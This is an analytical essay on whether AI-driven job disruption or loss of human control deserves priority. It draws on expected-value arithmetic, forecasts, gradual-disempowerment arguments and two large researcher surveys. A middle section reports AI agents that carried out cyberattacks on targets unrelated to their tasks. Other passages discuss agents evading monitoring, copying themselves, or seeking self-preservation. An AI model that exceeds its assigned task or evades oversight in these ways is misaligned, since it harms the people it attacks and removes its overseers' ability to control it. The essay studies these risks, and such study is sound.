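If one death counts as much as 100 lost jobs, loss of control ranks first once the chance of disaster passes 0.2%. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate would put loss of control first at every rate in the table, even though the disaster assumed here is much smaller than the extinction he has in mind.

So far the example counts only people alive today. Suppose the disaster also had a one in 100 chance of causing a permanent collapse that prevented 100 billion future people from ever living. If each of them counts as much as a living person, this adds the equivalent of 1 billion deaths to the disaster's 800 million. With a 1% chance of disaster, the expected loss rises from 8 million to 18 million, which is more than the loss from the disruption even if ten lost jobs count as much as one death. If future people count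 a tenth as much, the expected loss is only 9 million, and the disruption is still the larger loss at that rate. Someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody would keep the original ranking.

The assumed number of future people matters just as much. If there are 10 trillion and each counts fully, the expected loss exceeds 1 billion lives, and disruption takes priority only if losing a job is worse than dying. Some people conclude that preventing such a disaster should come before almost everything else, while others conclude that a method so sensitive to a guess about the distant future is a poor guide to policy.

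The next dollar also isn't always best spent on the larger expected loss. In one hypothetical case, a billion dollars could prevent a tenth of the harm from unemployment but only a hundredth of the risk of disaster. If 100 lost jobs count as much as one death, the chance of disaster is 1%, and only people alive today are counted, spending the money on unemployment would save the equivalent of 160,000 lives, while spending it on preventing disaster would save 80,000. Anyone who wants to spend the money on loss of control first must therefore also believe that the precautions work reasonably well.

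Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If its cures saved a million lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to about a million more deaths. To be worth those deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people by at least 0.125 percentage points (1 million ÷ 800 million).

### Whether the odds are good enough to multiply

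This arithmetic depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. One person's estimates can also vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years, and on another occasion as putting the existential threat above 50%. The second figure had no deadline, which may explain part of the difference. Surveys of forecasters and AI safety leaders collect more such estimates, but averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because each one is still a guess.

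Defenders of the calculation reply that doing nothing also assumes something about the odds, and that governments don't need a precise figure. In the example, a minister who considers 100 lost jobs as bad as one death only has to judge whether the chance of disaster is above or below 0.2%. Estimates of 1% and 10% are both above that threshold, so they lead to the same ranking.

This reply works well if there are good reasons to put the risk at several per cent, but not if the risk is tiny and matters only because the stakes are enormous. People can't reliably tell a 0.02% chance from a 0.5% chance, and such small probabilities can support opposite policies. A slowdown might prevent a catastrophe, or it might let a dictatorship build superintelligence first, and with enough future lives at stake either possibility could dominate the calculation. Bengio's rule avoids the arithmetic, but it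 doesn't help a government choose between two policies that both carry some risk.

### How soon it could happen

Some of the people closest to the technology think the danger could come very soon. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that he feared a swarm able to take over the internet could be possible within 6 to 12 months. In November, Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slowed development. Benton wrote that within a couple of years, people may be sharing the world with AI agents smarter than any human.

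A broader group of specialists gave longer timelines that spring. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The survey covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

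The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' median estimates gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

If loss of control requires AGI in this sense, these forecasts suggest it is unlikely within a year or two. But it may not require AGI. An AI system could be dangerous because it is excellent at programming and hacking, even if it is bad at other work, such as accounting. Maxwell reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly warned that AI doesn't need to match humans at everything to be dangerous. AGI could also arrive and remain under human control, so the panel's dates are not forecasts of disaster.

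The panel may also have underestimated how fast AI is improving. It forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take human experts. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel also answered before the summer, when, according to Amodei, progress became drastically faster because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors.

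In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). But if the share rose to 90%, research would be ten times as fast. How far the share can rise depends on whether AI can do the open-ended parts of research, at which Kapoor and colleagues found it still weak.

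Developers have also reported AI agents acting against their instructions outside the laboratory. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their systems had also carried out hacks. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI case and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Public attention to AI risk surged that September, after Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown.

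Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents "rogue" is misleading because it treats software like a person and hides other important issues, such as disclosure. OpenAI seems to have known about another incident for months before the public did. On this reading, the incidents mainly show that companies tested powerful software carelessly, a problem regulators could address with ordinary safety rules. Bengio's account of the same events, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, doesn't depend on agents having human motives. He calls the problem misalignment, meaning that AI systems behave in ways nobody intended.

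The incidents show that leading developers can't always keep their agents to their assigned tasks. The incidents are much weaker evidence that an agent could permanently resist people trying to stop it, and the case for putting loss of control first depends on agents gaining that ability soon.

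## The case that the two risks should not be ranked against each other

Some researchers argue that disruption and loss of control should not be ranked against each other. They give different reasons, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others. One is that disruption can itself lead to loss of control. Another is that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several separate disagreements. A third is that some measures reduce both risks, so governments can adopt them without deciding which risk matters more.

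### Smaller harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent system causes it abruptly, as in the thought experiment where an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. The accumulative hypothesis is that many lesser harms from many AI systems weaken societies over the years, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

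Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, and surveillance has destroyed people's trust in their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The same blackout would presumably do much less damage in a society where people had savings and believed official announcements.

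Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that none of them was as interconnected as the modern world, and she cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but because most economies recovered, it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

Her scenario also ends in war and social breakdown rather than in AI systems that nobody can overrule. It connects disruption with existential risk but barely covers loss of control.

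### How people could lose influence step by step

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, connect social disruption with loss of control. They argue that people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures through many small changes, without any AI system seizing power. These institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people to function, a need that AI could remove.

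A company depends on staff who can quit and on customers who have wages to spend. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, the company replaces its clerks and later the managers who supervised them. Its competitors have to do the same or lose business. People then earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

Governments depend on people too. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and has to keep enough of them content. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the policing, a government can ignore the public with little consequence. Elections may continue even as politicians rely on AI systems to recommend laws and draft them.

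The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with its followers. If AI systems produce most of the news, songs and conversation, harmful ideas can keep spreading without healthy, productive people to pass them on.

Losses in one area then make the others worse. People without wages have little money for political campaigns, and a government that doesn't need them has little reason to tax AI companies on their behalf. The result would be what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, people could be numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered.

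Oil states are a partial precedent for governments funded by AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which rely mainly on oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their citizens. The paper's claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia. Many Saudis live comfortably but cannot vote out their rulers, which illustrates disempowerment better than poverty would. Norway is a counterexample because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

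### Whether it takes superintelligence, or misaligned AI

Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can replace people in most kinds of work, including management and government, which is close to what forecasters mean by AGI. It does not require a sudden leap in capability or an AI system that seeks power. AI is still some way from that level, since the American payroll records that show fewer jobs for beginners also show total employment growing. If AI spreads as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, disempowerment would take longer, but slow adoption alone would not prevent it.

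It is harder to say whether the argument depends on AI being misaligned. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, accepts that wages could vanish but points out that the income would go to whoever owns the AI. Suppose workers now receive $60 of every $100 a country earns and owners receive $40. If AI did all the work and people owned all the AI, the owners would receive all $100. People as a group would be no poorer, but anyone who lived on wages alone would have no income.

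The critic sees a similar problem with the argument about the state. If AI were well aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could ask a truthful system where events were heading, and they would be few enough to agree on how to stay in charge. The critic guesses that every human losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

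Defenders of the argument can reply that companies and ministries, not individuals, will run most AI systems. A system could follow its company's instructions perfectly while the company served hardly anyone. For example, a woman whose pension fund holds shares in an AI-run firm is legally one of the firm's owners, but she may have no idea what it is doing or how to stop it. The critic also describes a version that seemed more convincing than expected, in which companies sell flattering assistants that play down the danger and customers prefer them to truthful ones. The AI systems in this version are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power.

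The argument is therefore stronger for most people than for everyone. If a few hundred people kept control of the AI systems, humans would not have lost control, but the result could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove them from power. Specialists also worry about this outcome. In Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave power centralization and unemployment each more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even with precautions.

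### Why institutions might not correct course

The same critic asks why people couldn't respond as the problem appeared, since a slow process would give them time to understand it and they could use advanced AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that in their scenarios every reaction makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

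These examples also show how protest could fail. The screenwriters had leverage because studios couldn't yet produce good scripts without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of leverage. The British government used troops against the machine-breakers, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A government with automated security forces would not need soldiers willing to obey. Protest is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people protesting.

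Early on, however, there may be little to protest against. It is sensible for a health minister to let an AI system allocate hospital beds if it saves more lives, and for the next minister to stop training staff to do the job by hand. Together, though, such decisions could leave nobody able to take the work back. Competition adds pressure to hand over decisions, since a country that insists on human ones may fall behind one that doesn't.

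*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the opposite objection to Jedlička's, that Kulveit and colleagues overestimate how well institutions now serve people and correct themselves. If a misinformed public can't recognize existing failures, it is unlikely to notice subtler ones. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is even more pessimistic. Its author expects the problem to remain even if humanity avoids a faster AI catastrophe, and doesn't know of any good solution.

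Jedlička's best point is that countries differ. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers, for instance, may help it absorb job losses that would cause turmoil elsewhere. As long as some large countries keep people in charge, disempowerment isn't global, and other countries can still learn from them. But he accepts that people's past success at correcting mistakes doesn't guarantee that they can correct AI that is more intelligent than they are.

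### What "near-term" and "long-term" hide

The conceptual claim doesn't depend on any of these predictions. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that how advanced the AI is and when its effects arrive are both questions of time, whereas certainty and severity are reasons for choosing what to work on. All four are matters of degree. Treating them separately reveals problems that neither camp studies much, such as the long-term effects of existing AI. A biased lending program is a "near-term" technology, but if it refuses mortgages to families in one district, their grandchildren may still be poorer fifty years later, which is a "long-term" harm.

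Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division between people focused on near-term and long-term concerns a mistake. Policies and research choices made now may determine how later AI develops, so people worried about the distant future have reason to care about them. They also suggest that researchers who study present harms could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study long-term risks. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposes distinguishing instead between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. This would put researchers who study biased lending in the same group as those who study rogue agents.

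Better labels than "near-term" and "long-term" would prevent some pointless arguments, but they wouldn't settle which problems should come first. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves see a tension between working on problems that are well understood and working on those that could be most extreme. They also trace some of the dispute to moral disagreements, such as whether to help the worst-off first or whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future generations.

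Gradual disempowerment is also hard to classify by whether people can still fix the problem, because it would be fixable at first but not later, and nobody may notice when that changes.

### One cause, different remedies

If AI's replacement of human labour leads to both unemployment and disempowerment, one policy may not prevent both. A government could pay everyone who loses a job a generous income and abolish poverty without giving them any new power over its decisions. If the government no longer needed them, it could also cut the payments.

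A token tax, which is a tax on the use of AI models measured in tokens (the chunks of text they process), illustrates the difficulty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends adopting one soon, before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax might slow the replacement of workers by AI, and its revenue could support people who lose their jobs. But a government funded mainly by token taxes would depend on AI companies much as an oil state depends on oil. The tax would need further safeguards, such as a constitutional right to a share of the revenue, to protect people's influence as well as their income.

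Sudden loss of control calls for different measures from gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) proposes preventing the gradual kind in large part by managing how people adopt AI and making sure they can meet their needs. Those measures would do little to stop an agent that had already copied itself to other computers. Kasirzadeh also recommends different policies for her two kinds of risk. For decisive risks she wants central controls like those on nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risks a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She thinks governments can combine the two systems.

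### Policies that serve both concerns

The central idea of *Bridging the gap: the case for an 'incompletely theorized agreement' on AI policy*, taken from law, is that people who disagree about principles can still agree on what to do. For example, two legislators can vote for the same bill requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, even if one is responding to chatbots that have defamed her constituents and the other wants early warning of agents that escape their developers' control.

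Independent testing could also help with both risks. An outside laboratory with legal access to new models could check whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves and whether an agent tries to switch off its monitoring software. The tests would differ, but they could rely on the same access rights and much of the same equipment.

Liability is less evenly useful across the two risks. A company that has to pay for the harm its products cause has a reason to make them safer, which is why both the Center for AI Safety and the AI Now Institute supported liability in 2023. But it works best when the company can afford the damages. If $100 billion in damages would bankrupt a company, the threat of a $1 trillion claim gives it little extra reason to be careful. After a permanent loss of control, there may also be no court to hear the case.

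The details of a liability law can make the two aims conflict. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through a new kind of company, the A-corp, with a human owner and its own assets, so that somebody could be held responsible for what the agents did. The article considers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems run a growing share of the economy. It replies that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, and that owners won't willingly let an agent spend the firm's money on goals of its own. The second reply depends on owners knowing what their agents are doing.

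Other measures address only one concern. A reliable way to shut down an AI agent that resists would greatly reduce the risk of loss of control, but it wouldn't help translators who have lost clients to AI. People disagree more sharply about publishing the weights of advanced models. Those who fear that a few companies will control AI often favour it, because universities can then inspect the models and small firms can build on them. Many people who fear loss of control consider it among the worst things a developer could do, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. People who put present harms first disagree among themselves about it, because anyone can remove the safeguards from a published model and use it to make sexual deepfakes.

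Shared policies also leave open how to divide the money. Suppose a new testing agency can afford 100 inspectors. Some candidates can find bias in hiring software, others can test whether an AI agent can break out of a secure computer, and few can do both. Experiments suggest that hearing about existential risk doesn't make people less worried about present harms, but every inspector the director hires for one job is one fewer for the other. The legislators who created the agency never had to agree on which job mattered more, so the director will have to decide.

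## What AI researchers worry about and what odds they give extinction

People on both sides of the argument over priorities cite AI researchers, and each side can find support in two large surveys. In one, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only 3.4% of the researchers who described their greatest worry about AI mentioned existential risk. Although the figures look similar, they aren't comparable, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of respondents.

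Both surveys also predate the models released in 2025 and 2026. Researchers answered the first in October 2023 and the second in June and July 2024.

### Eleven scenarios

AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, ran the first survey. It wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. The survey showed 1,345 of the respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years: none, a little, substantial or extreme.

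| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation of labour leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

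Two other scenarios come closest to loss of control. In one, a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and people end up with less say in decisions. The article gives no exact percentage for either, only that every scenario passed 30%. In the preprint of the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that six of the eleven scenarios worried more than half of respondents. Five of those six are the top five in the table, so at least one of the two wrong-goals scenarios worried no more than half. In the chart of all eleven, ranked from most to least extreme concern, the catastrophe is seventh and the loss of human decision-making is tenth.

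These answers don't show that researchers consistently put disruption ahead of loss of control. Automation that leaves most people powerless is an extreme form of disruption, and fewer than half found it very concerning. In most of the scenarios that drew the most concern, people use AI to harm other people, and one of these, the engineered virus, could kill millions. Grace and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings mix likelihood with severity. Deepfakes were already spreading in 2023, so researchers could worry about them without making a forecast.

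### A median of 5%

The same survey asked nearly all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability was 5% for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 10% for the best. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

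Researchers answered a second, direct question about the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was again 5%, with or without a 100-year limit, but it was 10% among researchers asked only about extinction through loss of control. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, a post about the previous survey in 2022, warns against the common mistake of reading a median of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the median is 5%, although two of them think the danger is considerable and two think it is close to nil. The mean of those answers is about 15%, and the actual survey had a similar pattern. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*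 (2023), the mean answer to the direct question was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

An answer of 5% also doesn't show what a researcher would work on first. The survey's closest questions were about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced AI would deliver exactly what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 30% thought it less valuable. In another part of the survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

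Seventy per cent did want society to give AI safety research a higher priority. It is hard to tell whether this reflects concern about social disruption or about loss of control, because the question defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks. Its examples included making AI systems easier for humans to interpret, which would help a bank explain why it refused a loan and help a laboratory spot a deceptive model.

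Other surveys have found less concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

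### The greatest worry

The second large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), came from University College London. The team drew their sample from an online archive where researchers post papers, often before publication. They invited 99,516 people who had contributed to papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language between January 2020 and February 2024, so the sample included social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who use it. They analysed 4,260 responses from people working in more than 90 countries, about three-quarters of them in universities or research organizations.

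The survey's open-text question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found it unhelpful, and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and proposed 65 categories, which the team discussed and refined before sorting the rest. The final list had 51 categories, and each answer could go into up to three.

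The most common worry was malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, but it made up only 10.6% of answers. It was followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) came up more often than existential risk (3.4%), and 1.4% said that nothing about AI worried them. One respondent in the malicious-use category dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about what people would do with much less intelligent systems.

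The 3.4% understates how many researchers had something like loss of control in mind, because the team put related worries into other categories.

| Category | Share of answers | What one respondent worried about |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it serves human interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Rogue AI taking over, and human extinction |
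| Advanced AI | 2.0% | AGI |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI arriving before people have made it safe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans losing power as AI systems become more capable |

The shares for these five categories add up to 12.0%, but an answer such as "misaligned AI will wipe us out" could count in two of them. Across all the categories, the shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into roughly 1.4 categories. The share of answers in at least one of the five is therefore between 4.0%, if every answer in the smaller categories was also in the largest, and 12.0%, if no answer was in more than one of the five.

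That range depends on how the answers were categorized. "Disempowerment" includes people who feared that automation would rob life of meaning, which is a social harm rather than a loss of control. But a further 1.9% worried about a lack of human oversight. O'Donovan and colleagues give the example of people delegating important decisions to algorithms, which resembles what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Including that category would raise the upper bound to about 14%.

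However the answers are grouped, more researchers worried most about what people do with AI than about AI escaping human control. O'Donovan and colleagues merged four categories about how people use AI: malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. Their shares add up to 26.8%, or nearly 25% if each answer is counted once. At 12%, loss of control would overtake malicious use as the largest worry only if the loss-of-control categories were merged and the four about use were kept separate.

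Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more enthusiastic about AI in some ways and more worried in others. The team asked about AGI without defining it, and 51% agreed it was inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. When the first results came out, Tech Brew (2025) reported that this group tended to see more benefits than risks.

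### Why both results can be true

Researchers can give extinction a 5% chance and still name another worry first. If 100 researchers each gave extinction a 5% chance but worried most about deepfakes, which are already misleading voters, their median in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%, and none of them would name existential risk in the London survey. Someone who puts extinction at 0.1% might still name it as the greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad. In the actual AI Impacts results, 86% of respondents were concerned about false information, and the median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5%.

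Each team nevertheless draws a stronger conclusion than its question supports. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Asking about the single greatest worry can't establish that, and their reading fits poorly with the finding that half the sample thought AGI was inevitable. Grace and colleagues say that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". Many researchers do take the possibility seriously, but a person can give it a 5% chance and seldom think about it.

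### The dispute over framing

O'Donovan and colleagues in London write that the AI Impacts survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. When they first released their own results in April 2025, they said they wanted to hear from a wider community whose views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". Critics quoted in Scientific American had complained instead that the survey's extinction questions named no mechanism.

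The objection to forecasting is good, and the AI Impacts results support it. Respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. A separate group gave even odds that machines would be able to do the same for every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

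The complaint about hidden disagreement is weaker, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers along with the medians. Answers varied widely, with about 42% of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance and one in ten giving them at least 25%. The researchers also asked about the everyday risks of misinformation, bias and inequality, and half the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction.

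In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace gives two reasons for asking for uncertain guesses. First, the answers show that some people working in AI are worried about existential risk, although people had often assumed that nobody was. Second, governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than those of whichever official has to decide. She calls the numbers rough estimates, more useful as a reason to investigate the risk than as a basis for action. She also concedes that respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes other than literal extinction, because the question included severe disempowerment and some people mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

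### Who answered, and who didn't

The teams also disagree about whose sample is more trustworthy, starting with the response rate of the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6%, and AI Impacts puts it at 4%. Both are correct, because the higher figure includes everyone who started the survey and the lower one includes only those whose answers the team analysed.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | University College London, 2024 |
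|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 working addresses | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Counted in the results | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts' rate was two to three times as high at every stage, even allowing for the failed addresses it excludes from its total. It paid respondents $50 or an equivalent reward, while the London team offered nothing.

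A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. AI Impacts described its topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. It also looked up 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't, and found that women, industry researchers and highly cited authors were underrepresented among those who answered. Grace argues that none of this explains the 5% median, because respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else.

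That is good evidence that campaigners did not take over the survey, but the exact figure is still uncertain because 85% of those contacted never answered. Among respondents, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If 48% of non-respondents would have done so, the share for the whole group would be 49.5% (0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48%), and the median would fall below 5%. A ten-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is plausible, since groups of respondents already differ by nearly that much. AI Impacts reports that only 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

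The broader finding, that many researchers take the danger seriously, depends less on who answered the survey. Even if nobody who ignored the invitation would have given odds of 5% or more, the respondents who gave such odds would still make up almost 9% of everyone contacted.

AI Impacts also criticizes the London team for not being transparent about how it chose the survey population and for excluding 20% of completed surveys. The March 2026 paper largely answers the first complaint by explaining how the team built its list and picked names from it at random. It also says the team analyzed only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which may account for the exclusions. The complaint about non-response is stronger, because O'Donovan and colleagues assume their sample has some self-selection bias but don't estimate how much. The survey was also available only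 in English.

Most of the people invited to each survey did not take part, and the two surveys draw on different populations, so small differences between them mean little. But only an enormous bias could have produced the London survey's 3.4% if the true share were a majority.

### Whether researchers have changed their minds

Views on the pace of AI can change quickly. In the 2022 survey, before the release of ChatGPT, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release, that date moved up to 2047. Researchers have since seen far more capable models, and developers have reported AI agents carrying out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

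The median probability that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though their forecasts of when AI would arrive changed. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ, written after the 2023 results appeared in a journal, still lists the new results as "coming soon". The 2024 answers would also predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

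### How well researchers know the safety literature

If some researchers dismiss loss of control because they have never come across the arguments for it, their low estimates should count for less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this explanation by asking 111 AI specialists how well they knew several concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

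77% of these specialists still agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought such risks were generally overstated and 42% considered AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research.

Field sorts the answers into two outlooks. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Respondents who knew the safety concepts leaned towards the second view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could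 always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

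The sample makes the correlation even harder to interpret. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship programme. There were only about ten of them, but they would be expected to know the concepts and worry about the risks, so they alone could have produced part of the correlation.

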